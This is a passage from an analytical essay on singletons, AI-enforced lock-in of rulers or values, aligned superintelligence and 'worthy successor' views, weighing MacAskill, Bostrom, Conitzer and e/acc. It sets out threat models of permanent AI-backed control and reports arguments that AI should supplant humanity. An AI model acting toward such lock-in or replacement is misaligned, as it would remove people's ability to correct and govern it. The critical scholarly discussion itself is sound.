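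The evidence for this comes from people and human institutions. Officials want status, money and safety for themselves, whereas two copies of a paperclip maximizer in different data centres would value a paperclip equally whichever of them made it. The copies might disagree about how to make the most paperclips, but a war would reduce the number they could make, so they would have a strong reason to settle the disagreement by testing their methods, or even by tossing a coin. Tivy's argument therefore applies better to a singleton whose parts want different things, such as a world government run by people, than to one made of copies that continue to share a goal.

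Distance makes it harder for a single power to stay united. A message takes about 100,000 years to cross the Milky Way and about 2.5 million years to reach the Andromeda galaxy, so no central authority could settle disputes at that range. The agents in a singleton that spanned many galaxies would have to act as the others expected without asking them, and its unity would depend almost entirely on every agent keeping the same goals.

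### What the mathematics rules out

Tivy suggests that mathematics makes lasting unity impossible in principle, and cites four results about the limits of formal reasoning. Kurt Gödel proved that a consistent system of axioms cannot prove its own consistency if it is rich enough for ordinary arithmetic and a computer could list its axioms. Martin Löb proved that such a system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" only when it can prove P itself. Alfred Tarski proved that such a system cannot define truth for its own language. Alan Turing proved that no program can correctly determine, for every possible program, whether that program will ever stop.

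These results do create a difficulty for an AI that rewrites itself. Suppose it hands control to a successor only if it can prove that anything the successor proves safe really is safe. If the successor uses the same axioms, the AI would have to prove that its own proofs can always be trusted, and Löb's theorem rules this out. According to Tivy, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky works, spent about twenty years looking for designs that would provably keep their goals and gave up.

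But the political conclusion doesn't follow from Turing's result, which rules out only a method that works for every program. We can still prove that some programs will stop, such as one that counts to ten. A superintelligence would need to find only one successor that it could check. It could also leave the code that enforces its rules unchanged and improve only its other abilities.

A system can also work without proof that it will. Engineers cannot prove that a bridge will stand for a century, but many bridges do. A ruler might accept a one-in-a-million chance of losing control. The theorems also apply equally to a small computer with many rivals and to a machine that rules a galaxy, so they are no reason to think that taking over the world in particular would be fatal. Tivy's case for that claim depends entirely on his argument about factions.

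Löb's theorem can even help agents to cooperate. Suppose two programs can read each other's code and have unlimited time, and each cooperates if it finds a proof of B, the statement that both cooperate. If B is provable, both programs will find the proof and cooperate, which makes B true. The programs can prove this conditional claim from their code. By Löb's theorem, B is then provable, so both programs cooperate. If one of them were programmed to cheat, B would be false and sound axioms would not prove it, so the honest program would not be exploited. Real agents have limited time and may have code that nobody can interpret, but better technology might reduce these practical obstacles.

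### How AI could make control last

Lock-in is a state in which some feature of the future, such as who rules or by which values, is very hard to change. *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, defines it in terms of probability, as a state in which far fewer long-run outcomes for that feature have a realistic chance than before. The feature can still change within that narrower range.

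MacAskill uses their work to explain how a world power could preserve a constitution. It would train an AI that understood the constitution and had the goal of enforcing it, then put that AI in charge of every military and police robot. It would store copies of the AI in many places in case some were destroyed. As the working copies learned and changed, the world power would start an original copy from time to time to check that they still had the same goal. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution.

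Storing the goal may be the easy part. Suppose a system keeps three copies of every bit, and each copy has a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong when the system checks it. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least two copies are wrong is about

3 × (10⁻⁶)² = 3 × 10⁻¹²

or three in a trillion. The system can then correct the odd one out and start again. More copies make errors rarer still, but they don't help if every copy has the same flaw or an attacker can change them all.

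Applying the goal is harder, and Tivy's point about values applies here. Madison's ghost would be faithful to the original constitution but would know nothing about computers. Similarly, an original copy of the AI that learns nothing may not understand the cases it has to judge, but its goals might change if it first has to learn about a strange new world. Designers could avoid this problem if an AI's goals were separate from the rest of its thinking, so that it could learn without altering them, but nobody knows whether a superintelligence would work that way.

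Technology could also remove some of the usual reasons regimes change. Rulers die and their successors disagree with them, but a digital ruler would not age. MacAskill imagines Stalin training an AI to imitate his personality and giving every post in the army and the Politburo to a copy of that AI. People could also make their own beliefs permanent or design the next generation to share them, and a regime that had designed its citizens to be loyal would not need to spy on them.

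None of this technology has to exist when a ruler first takes power. MacAskill describes a government that can secure its position for 10 years, uses that time to secure the next 20, and uses those 20 to secure the next 40. If the periods keep doubling, 27 of them will last more than a billion years. The government's chance of surviving them all depends on how likely it is to lose power in each one.

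| Chance of losing power in each period | Chance of lasting over a billion years |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 97% |
| 1% | 76% |
| 5% | 25% |
| 10% | 6% |

The last period alone is about 670 million years long, so a ruler would need extraordinary stability to keep the chance of losing power in each period as low as 10%. Hanson adds that the ruler would probably meet expanding alien civilizations after roughly a billion years, and competition would return.

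Preventing a race might take much less time. If launching probes to every reachable galaxy takes only hours of the Sun's energy output, a singleton could divide the galaxies, supervise the launches and then dissolve. If settled systems are easy to defend, the first owners could keep their shares. The probes' goals would still have to be very stable, because the probes would have to keep to the division during journeys of up to billions of years, possibly without a government at home to enforce it.

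### The price of permanence

A singleton that could protect good rules for a billion years could also protect bad ones. When a single state ruins its economy or mistreats its people, its citizens can see that others live better, they can leave, and rivals can overtake or invade it. Bostrom warns that none of these protections would work against a bad singleton, although a good one might guard against the danger by keeping many different societies within it. Assadi quotes the economist Bryan Caplan, who fears that a worldwide totalitarian state could safely stagnate, with no rival to fall behind. A ruler that wants only to stay in power could forbid almost any change.

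MacAskill thinks that people who seek the power of a world dictator are more likely than others to be sadistic or psychopathic. A dictator could in principle give up power, or think carefully about what is right. But moral progress often depends on having to answer critics, and a dictator would not have to.

A rough calculation shows how much risk of tyranny might be worth accepting. Let a good singleton preserve 100% of the future's potential value, let competition waste a share w of it, and let q be the chance that the singleton turns into a tyranny. Let a tyranny be worth −b, so that b is 0 if it is merely worthless and 1 if it is as bad as the best future is good. The singleton has the higher expected value if

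q < w / (1 + b)

If competition would waste 20% of the potential value, the singleton is worth the risk only if the chance of tyranny is below 20% when b is 0, or below 10% when b is 1. If competition would waste 60%, these limits rise to 60% and 30%. If Sandberg is right that races use little of the resources within reach, and if locusts never appear, the wasted share, w, could be close to zero and almost any risk of tyranny would be too high. The calculation leaves out wars between rivals, which would strengthen the case for a singleton, and the danger of creating one by force, which would weaken it.

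### Arrangements short of a single power

Assadi asks when competition would lead to an "evolutionary future", one that goes in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. Farming spread this way. Early farmers were sicker and worse fed than hunter-gatherers, but farming supported more people on the same land, so farmers usually won when the two groups fought over territory. Over thousands of years nearly everyone became a farmer, though nobody had chosen this for humanity.

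Assadi finds only three things that could prevent such a future: a world government, strong cooperation among several powers, or defences strong enough that a community can ignore its competitors. If one of them is necessary, the probability of an evolutionary future is at least

P(no world government) × P(no strong cooperation) × P(no strong defence)

where each probability after the first assumes that the earlier safeguards are missing. Someone who gives each safeguard a 50% chance must accept at least a 12.5% chance of an evolutionary future. To get the minimum below 1%, they would have to think each safeguard nearly 80% likely. These figures assume that humanity does not go extinct or lose control to AI first. The true chance could be higher than the minimum, because a world government might exist and still fail to restrain competition. An evolutionary future need not be bad, either,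 since competition also helped to produce much of what people value today.

Cooperation can work without a ruler. In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, divided their waters into numbered places, drew lots for them and moved along one place each day. They monitored the scheme themselves, so no outside authority had to enforce it. A similar agreement about space could divide up the stars and galaxies and otherwise leave each power to govern itself. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill suggests a treaty clause that would bar anyone from claiming resources beyond the Solar System without international agreement. Limits on using resources within the Solar System could start once the space economy reached 1% of the size of Earth's. Governments might accept such rules now because few expect the rules to matter soon.

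The fishers could see one another's boats, and someone who cheated one day gained only that day's catch, but a single self-replicating probe could start an expansion. If no energy were lost, accelerating Armstrong and Sandberg's 5-kilogram probe to 99% of the speed of light would take about 2.7 × 10¹⁸ joules, less than humanity now uses in three days. No one today is close to being able to make its antimatter fuel, but a treaty's enforcers would eventually have to catch every illegal launch.

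Agreements could also have an expiry date. Thomas Jefferson thought that every constitution should lapse after 19 years, because the Earth belongs to the living. MacAskill's more recent example is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. Its members began with interim agreements, opened negotiations on permanent ones after five years, and brought those into force four years later. Countries other than the United States were more willing to join because they knew the first terms were temporary. For digital minds, he suggests counting time in computation instead of years, because minds that thought a thousand times as fast as humans would experience 20,000 years under a 20-year law.

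An expiry date is useful only if the people in power obey it. A government that can secure its position for 10 years might use that time to make sure the law never lapses. Some decisions also cannot be temporary. The parties to a treaty can ban launches for 20 years and then reconsider, but they can't easily take back a galaxy from someone who has settled and fortified it. Temporary rules are therefore better suited to delaying settlement than to dividing what people have already settled.

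Strong defence would reduce the need to enforce a treaty. Assadi compares this to the Andaman Islands, where hunter-gatherers kept their way of life for thousands of years because farmers could not reach them by sea. Several powers that were safe from one another could each follow their own values, and one tyranny would not ruin everything. But nobody could rescue the people living under that tyranny, and locusts could keep whatever they had claimed. Strong defence would also make the original division of space very hard to change. If whoever arrived first became the owner, the powers would still have a reason to race.

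A treaty dividing the resources could remove that reason, and strong defence could preserve the division. MacAskill argues that the United States should prefer a guaranteed 80% of a very large gain to an 80% chance of all of it and a 20% chance of nothing. Other powers could reason the same way if extra resources matter less to them the more they have. A power that valued every additional galaxy equally would be indifferent between these options, and might refuse a treaty offering it 80% if it thought its chance of winning everything was higher.

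## A superintelligence that serves human ends

A treaty or a singleton could prevent a wasteful race for the galaxies, but someone would still have to decide what to use them for. The obvious proposal is to let a human-aligned superintelligence decide. How well it used the galaxies would depend on which human wants it served and how good those wants were.

### Orders, preferences and reflection

A superintelligence could obey people's orders, satisfy the preferences they have now, or do what they would want if they knew the facts and had thought carefully.

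Suppose a government orders a superintelligence to build more chicken farms because voters want cheaper chicken. A machine that obeys orders builds the farms. One that satisfies present preferences might work out that voters care about price and taste, not farms, and grow the same meat from cells in a tank if that is cheaper. One that follows people's reflective wishes does what voters would want if they understood what chickens feel and had thought about it for years. They might want all chicken farming to stop, even if chicken became a luxury, and the machine would then close farms that nearly everyone today wants to keep open.

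A superintelligence that obeys orders keeps people in charge, but it gives enormous power to whoever issues the orders. One that satisfies people's present preferences spreads that power more widely, but also preserves their mistakes and prejudices. One that does what people would want on reflection could correct these mistakes, but only by overruling what they want now.

Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition is the best-known version of the reflective approach. He asks what we would wish if we knew more, thought faster, were more like the people we want to be and had grown up together for longer. He adds that the machine should improve and interpret our wishes as we would want it to. This is circular, because the machine needs some method of improving our wishes before it can find out which method we would choose.

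The machine would act only where these improved wishes agree, which could leave it with little to do. Nearly everyone might still want to cure diseases and prevent wars after any amount of reflection. But if people split evenly over chickens, or over what to build in distant galaxies, coherent extrapolated volition would not settle the question, and the designers would need some other rule.

### Whether the benefits require superintelligence

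*What Good is Superintelligent AI?* (2025) cites a 2024 prediction by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that superintelligence would fix the climate, establish a space colony, discover all of physics and bring massive prosperity. Some enthusiasts want to speed up AI development despite its demand for energy and water, because they expect a superintelligence to solve the climate crisis.

The main doubt raised in the paper is whether such problems require a mind that is superior in every way. Intelligence consists of many abilities, and more is not always better. Caterpillars, bats and chimpanzees each have abilities suited to their own way of life, and an extra ability can be a handicap if it uses more energy or produces more information than the animal can handle. We should therefore ask which abilities a particular problem requires. A machine with the greatest possible ability of every kind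 might need so much computing power and time that its answer to climate change came too late. A more limited system that could pick out the relevant information and work on human timescales would be more useful.

This argument is strongest against a machine of unlimited intelligence. A superintelligence only has to greatly exceed humans in nearly all domains, so it could be far below the maximum intelligence and still work quickly. The paper also casts doubt on whether engineers know how to build one, but it relies largely on work published between 2019 and 2024, and AI has changed considerably since then.

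Millions of children die every year from diseases that are easy to prevent. Preventing these deaths takes money, clinics and political will, which a cleverer machine would not necessarily supply. For unsolved scientific problems, narrower AI may be enough. Some systems already predict the shapes of proteins better than people can, without being good at much else, and similar systems might find many of the cures that people hope for. The case for a general superintelligence is stronger for projects that combine many abilities, such as settling other galaxies, and for people who would not live long enough to benefit from slower progress. Narrower systems can go wrong too, and according to the paper, they would bring a milder version of the same problem of making machines do what we intend.

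### Why survival may not bring a near-best future

Suppose a superintelligence did everything its supporters promise. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, argues that the result could still be a small fraction as good as the best future we could have had. He divides the future's expected value into two factors:

expected value = S × F

S is the probability that humanity avoids a near-total loss of value this century. F is the expected value of the future if it does, as a share of the value of the best feasible future. MacAskill uses illustrative figures close to his own views, with S at 80% and F at 10%, which give an expected value of 8%. Removing every threat to survival would raise this to 10%, a gain of two percentage points. Making every surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 80%, a gain of 72 points, or 36 times as much. The ratio is larger if survival is more likely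 and the futures we should expect are worse.

| S | F | Gain from removing all threats to survival | Gain from perfecting the futures in which we survive | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 2 points | 72 points | 36 |
| 95% | 5% | 0.25 points | 90.25 points | 361 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.01 points | 98.01 points | 9,801 |

On the first set of numbers, raising F from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as removing all threats to survival. But the comparison measures the size of the two problems, not how much anyone can do about them. MacAskill considers this limitation the strongest argument against his position. He thinks improving the futures in which we survive may be harder than making survival more likely, and he is not confident that it should have priority.

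The argument depends on the low value of F, so it matters what the percentages mean. MacAskill defines the best feasible future as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, and gives extinction a value of zero. A future is worth 10% if it is exactly as good as a gamble with a 10% chance of the best feasible future and a 90% chance of extinction. Many people would find it bizarre to rate a happy, peaceful world no higher than that gamble.

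MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse test this intuition by imagining a "common-sense utopia". A hundred billion people live wonderfully happy lives, on Earth or elsewhere, and can do almost anything that doesn't harm others. Bargaining has replaced war, nature has recovered, and animals suffer very little. If this world is worth more than half as much as the best feasible future, wealth and freedom might be enough to bring about a mostly great future. But they describe several ways a single error could make this utopia worth much less.

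The population might be too small. A galaxy full of flourishing people could be billions of times more valuable than one flourishing solar system, yet nobody in the solar system would notice anything missing. People might also be wrong about what makes a life go well. If only conscious experience counts, the best future might consist of machines in constant bliss, and a civilization of friends, artists and scientists would waste most of its resources. But a universe of blissful machines could lose almost all the value it might have had if friendship, knowledge and autonomy matter too.

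Digital minds would raise similar problems. People might treat them as property and make their lives far worse than they could be. If they had full voting rights, they could soon outnumber human voters and control society, which would be a disaster if human values are especially valuable. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that no choice is safe on every reasonable view, and they do not claim to know which view is right.

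They think the world is already making errors of this size. In 2025 people slaughtered more than 70 billion land animals in factory farms, which did not exist in 1900. In their view, the suffering of farm animals may outweigh most or all of the gains in human well-being over the last few centuries.

### How one bad factor can ruin the total

A simple model shows how one error could cancel so many successes. Suppose the value of the future is the product of several independent factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, and each is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. With N factors, the expected value is 2⁻ᴺ. With five factors, it is about 0.03, and a future better than three quarters of the others scores only 0.034. A future that scores 0.94, 0.98, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 on five factors but 0.03 on a sixth averages 0.78, but the product of its scores is only 0.021.

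Assuming that the factors are independent makes the model more pessimistic. A society that thinks carefully about animals might also think carefully about digital minds. If five factors always had the same score as one another, the expected value would be 1/6, about 17%, instead of 3%. The factors may also add together to some extent, so that plenty of happiness partly makes up for a lack of diversity.

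*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, a critical post, argues that MacAskill understates the implications of his own reasoning. If a future's value depends on hundreds of factors, the average future might have only 10⁻²⁰ of the value of a near-best one, and even a tiny chance of improving the future would then matter more than survival. This seems to compare the average with a future that is perfect in every respect, whereas MacAskill's best feasible future would itself fall short on many factors. In the model with 100 factors, the average future is worth about a tenth as much as the best feasible one. Almost all of that average comes from successes rarer than one in ten thousand, and a typical future is worth less than a trillionth as much as the best feasible one.

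The target could be wider if value levels off as resources grow, but Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* finds that this depends on how we combine good and bad things. Suppose we total them separately, each total levels off, and one star system of either takes us halfway to the limit. A single miserable star system would then remove half of the possible value from a civilization with 10²² flourishing ones. If we instead subtract the bad from the good before value levels off, small flaws matter much less. But then a million galaxies of misery, a million galaxies of equal happiness and one pleasant star system would together count as a mostly great future, which seems wrong.

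The disagreement could affect how much danger we should accept. Forethought compares a cautious plan with an ambitious one:

| Outcome | Cautious plan | Ambitious plan |
|---|---|---|
| Near-best future | 5% | 70% |
| Common-sense utopia | 90% | 0% |
| Extinction | 5% | 20% |
| Dystopia | 0% | 10% |

Someone unsure which moral theory is right has to compare how much these outcomes matter across theories, but there is no agreed way to do this. One method strongly favours the cautious plan, another slightly favours it, and a third favours the ambitious plan.

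A future can also have a low percentage of the best feasible value without being bleak. The people in it could have every reason to be glad they existed. In the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, a commenter points out that a future with a hundred-thousandth of that value may sound barren or hollow, but our own world, without any of its pain and harm, might not have a larger share.

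### Whether people would find the target

People can hit a narrow target if they aim at it. Very few ways of shaping metal produce an aircraft, but aircraft are common because engineers try to make things fly. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), also by Moorhouse and MacAskill, considers whether people would likewise aim at the best future.

Nearly everyone might come to hold the right moral view and want to act on it. Even a dictator might then produce a wonderful future, and a surprising number of readers of the essay's early drafts believed this. Superintelligent advisers could help by correcting factual and logical errors, which may cause much of today's moral disagreement. They could also show each person what he or she might conclude after millions of years of thought.

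Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that this would be enough. People now agree about the value of health and wealth partly because these help with almost any goal. Once everyone had as much of both as they could use, they would have to choose between final goals, such as bliss and getting what they want, and the best plan for one might be terrible for the other. Some of today's agreement also comes from pressure to conform. The Mormon Church, for example, had endorsed polygamy, but its president announced a revelation against it in 1890, under intense pressure from the US government.

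Further reflection could even drive people apart. Two people who start from the same place and each walk 10 metres will still be close together, but if they each walk 100 miles in slightly different directions, they may end up far apart. Superintelligent advisers would let people travel much further in their thinking. Past moral progress also depended on people who could protest against their treatment. Chickens can't protest, and engineers might design digital minds that enjoy serving others and never complain.

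Forethought considers partial agreement followed by trade a more likely route to a mostly great future. Suppose 1% of people want as much happiness as possible anywhere in the universe, while the other 99% care only about what happens in the Milky Way. Each group starts with a share of every galaxy proportional to its numbers. The minority could trade its 1% of the Milky Way for the majority's 99% of all the other galaxies, and both groups would get nearly everything they wanted. But if one group wanted to fill every galaxy with bliss and the other with art, they would gain nothing from such a trade.

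Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that extortion could cancel the gains from trade or leave the world worse off. Someone might threaten to create enormous suffering unless others paid to prevent it. An early lock-in could also prevent people from acting on anything they learned later.

MacAskill once put the expected value of the future, if we survive, at less than 1% of what it could be. The arguments for convergence and trade led him to raise this to around 10%, and after further analysis he settled on 5% to 10%. He therefore wants advanced AI to accept correction and also to have good, reflective values. He would aim for what he calls viatopia, a state from which society could guide itself towards a near-best future, rather than for any particular utopia. Existential risk would probably be very low in such a state, many moral views could flourish, and people would make major decisions after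 careful thought.

### What ants could ask of us

These proposals assume that a superintelligence could find out what we want and do it. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer, in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, argues that even an obedient superintelligence might fail us if it were as far above us as we are above ants. Because no human can give an example of an option that humans couldn't imagine, Conitzer reverses the roles and writes seven fictional memoirs by humans whom ants have somehow aligned with ant interests.

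In the first memoir, humans do the jobs that ants understand, such as building bridges for their colonies and killing anteaters with spears. When ants start dying of a disease, the humans keep doing these jobs well but don't investigate, because nobody has asked them to study diseases. The colonies collapse. In the second memoir, the humans can act more freely and get deep satisfaction from killing anteaters. They build enormous anteater farms, release the animals next to ant colonies and spear them. Sometimes an anteater eats many ants before the humans kill it. The ants could not have predicted this, and nobody could explain it to them afterwards, because they have no concept of a farm.

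Stricter rules prevent the farms but also most of the help. Humans who are allowed to study freely but act only in familiar ways identify a deadly fungus and do nothing about it. Humans who are allowed only to give information can tell the ants where food is, but can't explain infection. Others are allowed to act on their knowledge only if the ants would recognize what they are doing. They lead infected ants away from the colony but can't use an antifungal drug, and many colonies die.

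In the sixth memoir, the humans may do anything except change what is sacred to ants, including the structure of their hills. They spread through the galaxy to protect the ants from meteorites, volcanoes and new diseases. The ants stay on Earth, although they might have liked to live on other planets in slightly different hills. The seventh memoir is closest to coherent extrapolated volition. A council tries to work out what ants would want if they understood everything humans understand. After much disagreement, it decides that some ants would probably like to travel near the speed of light to see other colonies develop faster. But an ant that understood relativity would be so different from a real ant that there may be no fact about what real ants would want. The council may end up following its own ideas about what is good for ants.

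Most of these outcomes are failures even by the ants' own standard. Ants want their colonies to live, and humans who do exactly what the ants can ask let the colonies die. A superintelligence that did exactly what we asked could fail us in the same way if the greatest dangers and opportunities are ones we can't describe.

Humans do have an advantage over ants, because we can talk about our own ignorance. We can ask a machine to protect us from dangers we don't understand, and that request would have covered the fungus. But the machine would still decide what counts as protection, and it might choose something like the sixth memoir. We can also ask for explanations, and a patient enough machine might make the important choices clear to us. But Conitzer sees no reason to be confident that we can understand everything important. A century after physicists developed quantum theory, people still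 struggle to understand it intuitively.

Conitzer thinks many researchers implicitly have a more modest machine in mind, one that is far better than us only at certain things, or that imitates us very quickly and on a huge scale. Their methods may work well for such machines. For a true superintelligence, he suggests, doing the job really well might require solving every problem in philosophy. He doesn't think this is a reason to give up, because computer scientists often find good approximate solutions to problems they have little hope of solving exactly. The outcomes in some of the memoirs might also be tolerable. The ants in the sixth miss most of what the universe has to offer, but they are safer than any real ants.

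### Whether people could accept being looked after

Some people would dislike being in the ants' position even if every colony thrived, because the ants decide nothing. People spend much of their lives trying to control their surroundings. They try to stay alive, gather resources, use them efficiently and find better ways to do these things. If people would still want control after reflection, a superintelligence that ruled them would frustrate human ends however kindly it treated them.

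On this view, a good future with superintelligence would require a machine that pursued what we would want on reflection, kept improving its understanding of those wishes and never used its power for itself. Nobody knows how to build such a machine, and people might still resent not being in charge. This view is more pessimistic than MacAskill's. He fears that a pleasant future would fall far short of the best one, while this view holds that even a future that looks pleasant might be a dystopia for the people in it.

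But people's behavior is weak evidence that they want control for its own sake. Agents with almost any final goal will seek control, a tendency called instrumental convergence, so people might want it only as a means to safety, comfort or freedom. Airline passengers, for example, let a pilot fly the plane because they want to arrive. Even if people would insist on control after reflection, coherent extrapolated volition would take that into account. The machine would have to leave them the decisions they cared about, perhaps acting only to prevent catastrophes. It could then serve people without ruling them, though it would be less useful.

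### Whether human ends are too narrow

A superintelligence that served only humans could also be selfish on a cosmic scale. *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (Bostrom, 2024) suggests that there is probably a "cosmic host", a being or group of beings whose preferences and agreements dominate at the largest scale of everything that exists. It might consist of alien civilizations, superintelligences, gods, or whoever is running a simulation we live in. If the universe is infinite and roughly the same everywhere, it contains infinitely many advanced civilizations, even if we can never reach any of them.

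These beings might share norms, much as countries share the Geneva Conventions. Those that can't meet could still cooperate by predicting what the others would do and adjusting their own behaviour accordingly. Bostrom thinks we could have selfish reasons to respect such norms. We might meet some of these beings one day, or they might treat things we care about better in places they control if they expected us to cooperate.

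Bostrom also gives moral reasons. If everyone else in a sleeping compartment on a train wants the window open, a strong passenger shouldn't close it just because he can. And if there are moral truths, we have little reason to think our species is better at finding them than minds that surpass us in almost every other kind of knowledge. He therefore recommends that any superintelligence we build should become a "good cosmic citizen". It would respect the host's norms and contribute to the wider community, but might be free to use some of its resources for its own purposes. In the extreme case, a superintelligence fully aligned with the host would shut itself down if it concluded that the host would prefer it not to exist.

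Bostrom presents this as a draft and does not claim to cover every relevant consideration. The host's members may disagree or be at war. We know very little about what their norms require, so people can easily attribute their own preferences to the host. A superintelligence might make better guesses, but it might have no direct evidence about beings beyond its reach.

The host could also be powerful without being good. Bostrom says that more powerful civilizations may have more say over the norms. His comparison with an immigrant, who may have a duty to obey mildly harmful laws, doesn't extend to laws that demand atrocities. Conitzer asks whether we would accept it if the objectively right thing were to let humanity gradually die out and fill the universe with a society of lizards. Someone who answers no would put human ends first, whatever other minds had concluded.

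The two aims might conflict less often than this example suggests. Many people want to be good neighbours, so a human-aligned superintelligence could respect cosmic norms on our behalf. Bostrom also thinks that human wants are fairly easy to satisfy, because we would much rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1% chance of a hundred. As with a treaty that divides up space, this holds only for people who value each extra galaxy less than the last.

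### The Milky Way compromise

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom had already suggested a way of dividing the universe that relies on human wants being modest. Häggström recounts how Bostrom considers what would follow if hedonistic utilitarianism were true, so that only the balance of pleasure over suffering mattered. The best use of matter would then be to turn it into "hedonium", whatever arrangement of matter produces the most pleasure per kilogram and second. Human brains are nowhere near that efficient, so a superintelligence that followed this morality would turn us into hedonium too.

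Bostrom's compromise is to turn almost all of the accessible universe into hedonium but keep a small preserve, such as the Milky Way, where humans and other animals could flourish for billions of years. On Ord's count of 20 billion reachable galaxies, this would reduce the total pleasure by about one part in 20 billion. A strict utilitarian could still object that giving up the Milky Way for a few billion humans would be an enormous sacrifice, since on Bostrom's figures from 2003, its roughly 10¹¹ stars could support about 10³⁶ simulated people at once. But if humans controlled the superintelligence and refused to create any hedonium without the preserve, the utilitarian would do far better by accepting the compromise.

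The compromise is possible only if the designers can choose the superintelligence's goals. If any sufficiently intelligent agent would discover the true morality and have to act on it, and that morality were hedonistic utilitarianism, the superintelligence would not leave us the Milky Way.

If the designers can choose, a more serious objection is that the compromise protects humanity but gives nearly everything else to one moral theory. If pleasure is not the only thing that matters, the compromise could be the kind of error that MacAskill and Moorhouse describe, leaving 20 billion galaxies full of bliss but without friendship, knowledge or variety. People could instead divide the galaxies among several theories, but an equal split among five would give each only a fifth. Some suffering-focused and environmentalist views would oppose settling most of the galaxies at all.

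Humanity could also keep the Milky Way and put off deciding what to do with the other galaxies until it knew more. By Ord's figures, waiting a million years would put only about 0.02% of the reachable galaxies out of reach, as long as nobody else claimed them in the meantime.

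## A superintelligence that follows a direction in nature

A teleological superintelligence would take its goal from nature, whereas a human-aligned one requires someone to decide which humans it serves and what they would want after reflection. Advocates of the teleological kind believe that the universe has been moving in one direction for billions of years, and that a superintelligence would be worth creating because it would continue this movement. They disagree about what is growing, why anyone should help it grow, and whether humans would be part of the result.

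### The Omega Point and the waking universe

Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French Jesuit priest and palaeontologist, gave the idea its best-known religious form in *The Phenomenon of Man*, published in 1955, shortly after his death. He believed that matter has an inner life, which deepens as the matter becomes more complex. Atoms formed molecules, molecules formed cells, and some cells formed animals with larger and more centralized nervous systems. Humans then added what he called the noosphere, a layer of thought around the Earth. Because people were multiplying on a round planet with limited room, he expected their minds to draw closer together until they reached a final union, the Omega Point.

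Teilhard's evidence was mainly the fossil record, in which animals with larger brains appear late. He promoted the trend for a religious reason. He identified Omega with God, who in his view already exists and draws creation towards himself, so people who help minds to unite are responding to God's love. He insisted that people would become more fully themselves in this union rather than dissolve into it.

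Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor, describes a technological version of this direction in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He divides history into six epochs, the first four of which store patterns of information in atoms, DNA, brains and technology. In the fifth, people merge with their machines, and in the sixth, intelligence spreads through the universe and turns its matter and energy into computers. Kurzweil calls this the universe waking up. As evidence, he says that the major steps have come at ever shorter intervals, and that the computing power a dollar can buy has grown exponentially for about a century. He thinks this process brings more knowledge, beauty, creativity and love, and so moves towards what believers have called God, though it never gets there.

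### Effective accelerationism

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a movement to speed up technology, especially AI. Jezos and bayeslord (2022) give what they call a physics-first account of it in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. "Beff Jezos" is the pseudonym of the physicist Guillaume Verdon, who founded the movement, according to Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026).

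Jezos and bayeslord start from "dissipative adaptation", the physicist Jeremy England's theory about matter that receives energy from outside. They take it to mean that the future is much more likely to be one in which matter has rearranged itself to capture more free energy and turn it into entropy, or disorder. Living things do this, and more copies do it faster, which is why life reproduces. Intelligence helps living things find more resources. In their view, companies and states are larger organisms that compete for resources, and capitalism is a form of intelligence because it moves resources to those that are useful to civilization. They see a superintelligence as the next step in this process.

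Jezos and bayeslord want people to follow what they call the "will of the universe" by helping civilization find and use energy on ever larger scales. They have no particular allegiance to biological life. They expect intelligence to move into other materials so it can spread to the stars, since most free energy lies beyond our planet.

Jezos and bayeslord also oppose central control, and cite the biologist Ronald Fisher's theorem that average fitness rises faster when fitness varies more. Suppose half of a population has one surviving offspring each, the other half has three, and offspring take after their parents. The average is 2 and the variance is 1. In the next generation, three quarters belong to the type that has three offspring, so the average rises to 2.5. This increase of 0.5 is the variance divided by the old average. Jezos and bayeslord conclude that civilization adapts best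 when people are free to try many things, and that heavy regulation slows adaptation.

### Land, Tivy and Faggella

The British philosopher Nick Land described capitalism as a kind of intelligence long before e/acc existed, as Jezos and bayeslord acknowledge in a footnote. In *Against Orthogonality*, a 2013 blog essay, he argues that intelligence itself is what increases. He cites Omohundro's basic drives, which give nearly any agent a reason to become more intelligent. Land adds that an agent that uses its intelligence only to improve its intelligence will outcompete one that diverts some of it to another purpose, such as making paperclips. Competition would then leave only agents whose final goal is to think better. Land doesn't present this as good for humans, and he regards the wish to keep intelligence serving human ends as futile and contemptible.

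Wolf Tivy, who argued in Palladium that no singleton could last, thinks the process that created us may itself be good. He doesn't name one quantity that must increase. He says values are guesses about what will work, which are tested against reality, and only some survive. As evidence that this selection is good, he points out that it produced us and everything we value. The process also produced war and death, but he thinks these help prevent any single power from overthrowing it. He calls the belief that the process is good a leap of faith that no formal system of thought could prove or refute.

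Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher and podcaster, wants humanity to create a "worthy successor". According to Sutner's *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans*, Faggella means a being more capable and intelligent than the whole human species, better at surviving and, "subsequently", of greater moral worth. He borrows Spinoza's word "potentia" for all the powers by which living things keep themselves going. He points to the growth of these powers from simple organisms to humans as evidence that they can grow much further. The Trajectory's *A State-Space of Positive Posthuman Futures* is part of his interview series on which posthuman intelligences would deserve to steer the future.

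At a symposium in New York in September 2025, Faggella asked the audience to think of consciousness as a flame and of humanity as the torch that carries it. If AI could carry the flame much further, he suggested, perhaps we should let it. Vox reports that the audience applauded loudly. Faggella also thinks we have little choice. He told Sutner and a co-host that humanity would probably fade out soon after artificial general intelligence arrives, and that people could at best try to arrange "a nice way of bowing out".

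These arguments all base a goal for a superintelligence on a direction in nature. They work only if nature has such a direction, the direction gives someone a reason to promote it, and a superintelligence that promoted it as far as possible would produce something worth having.

### Whether nature has a direction

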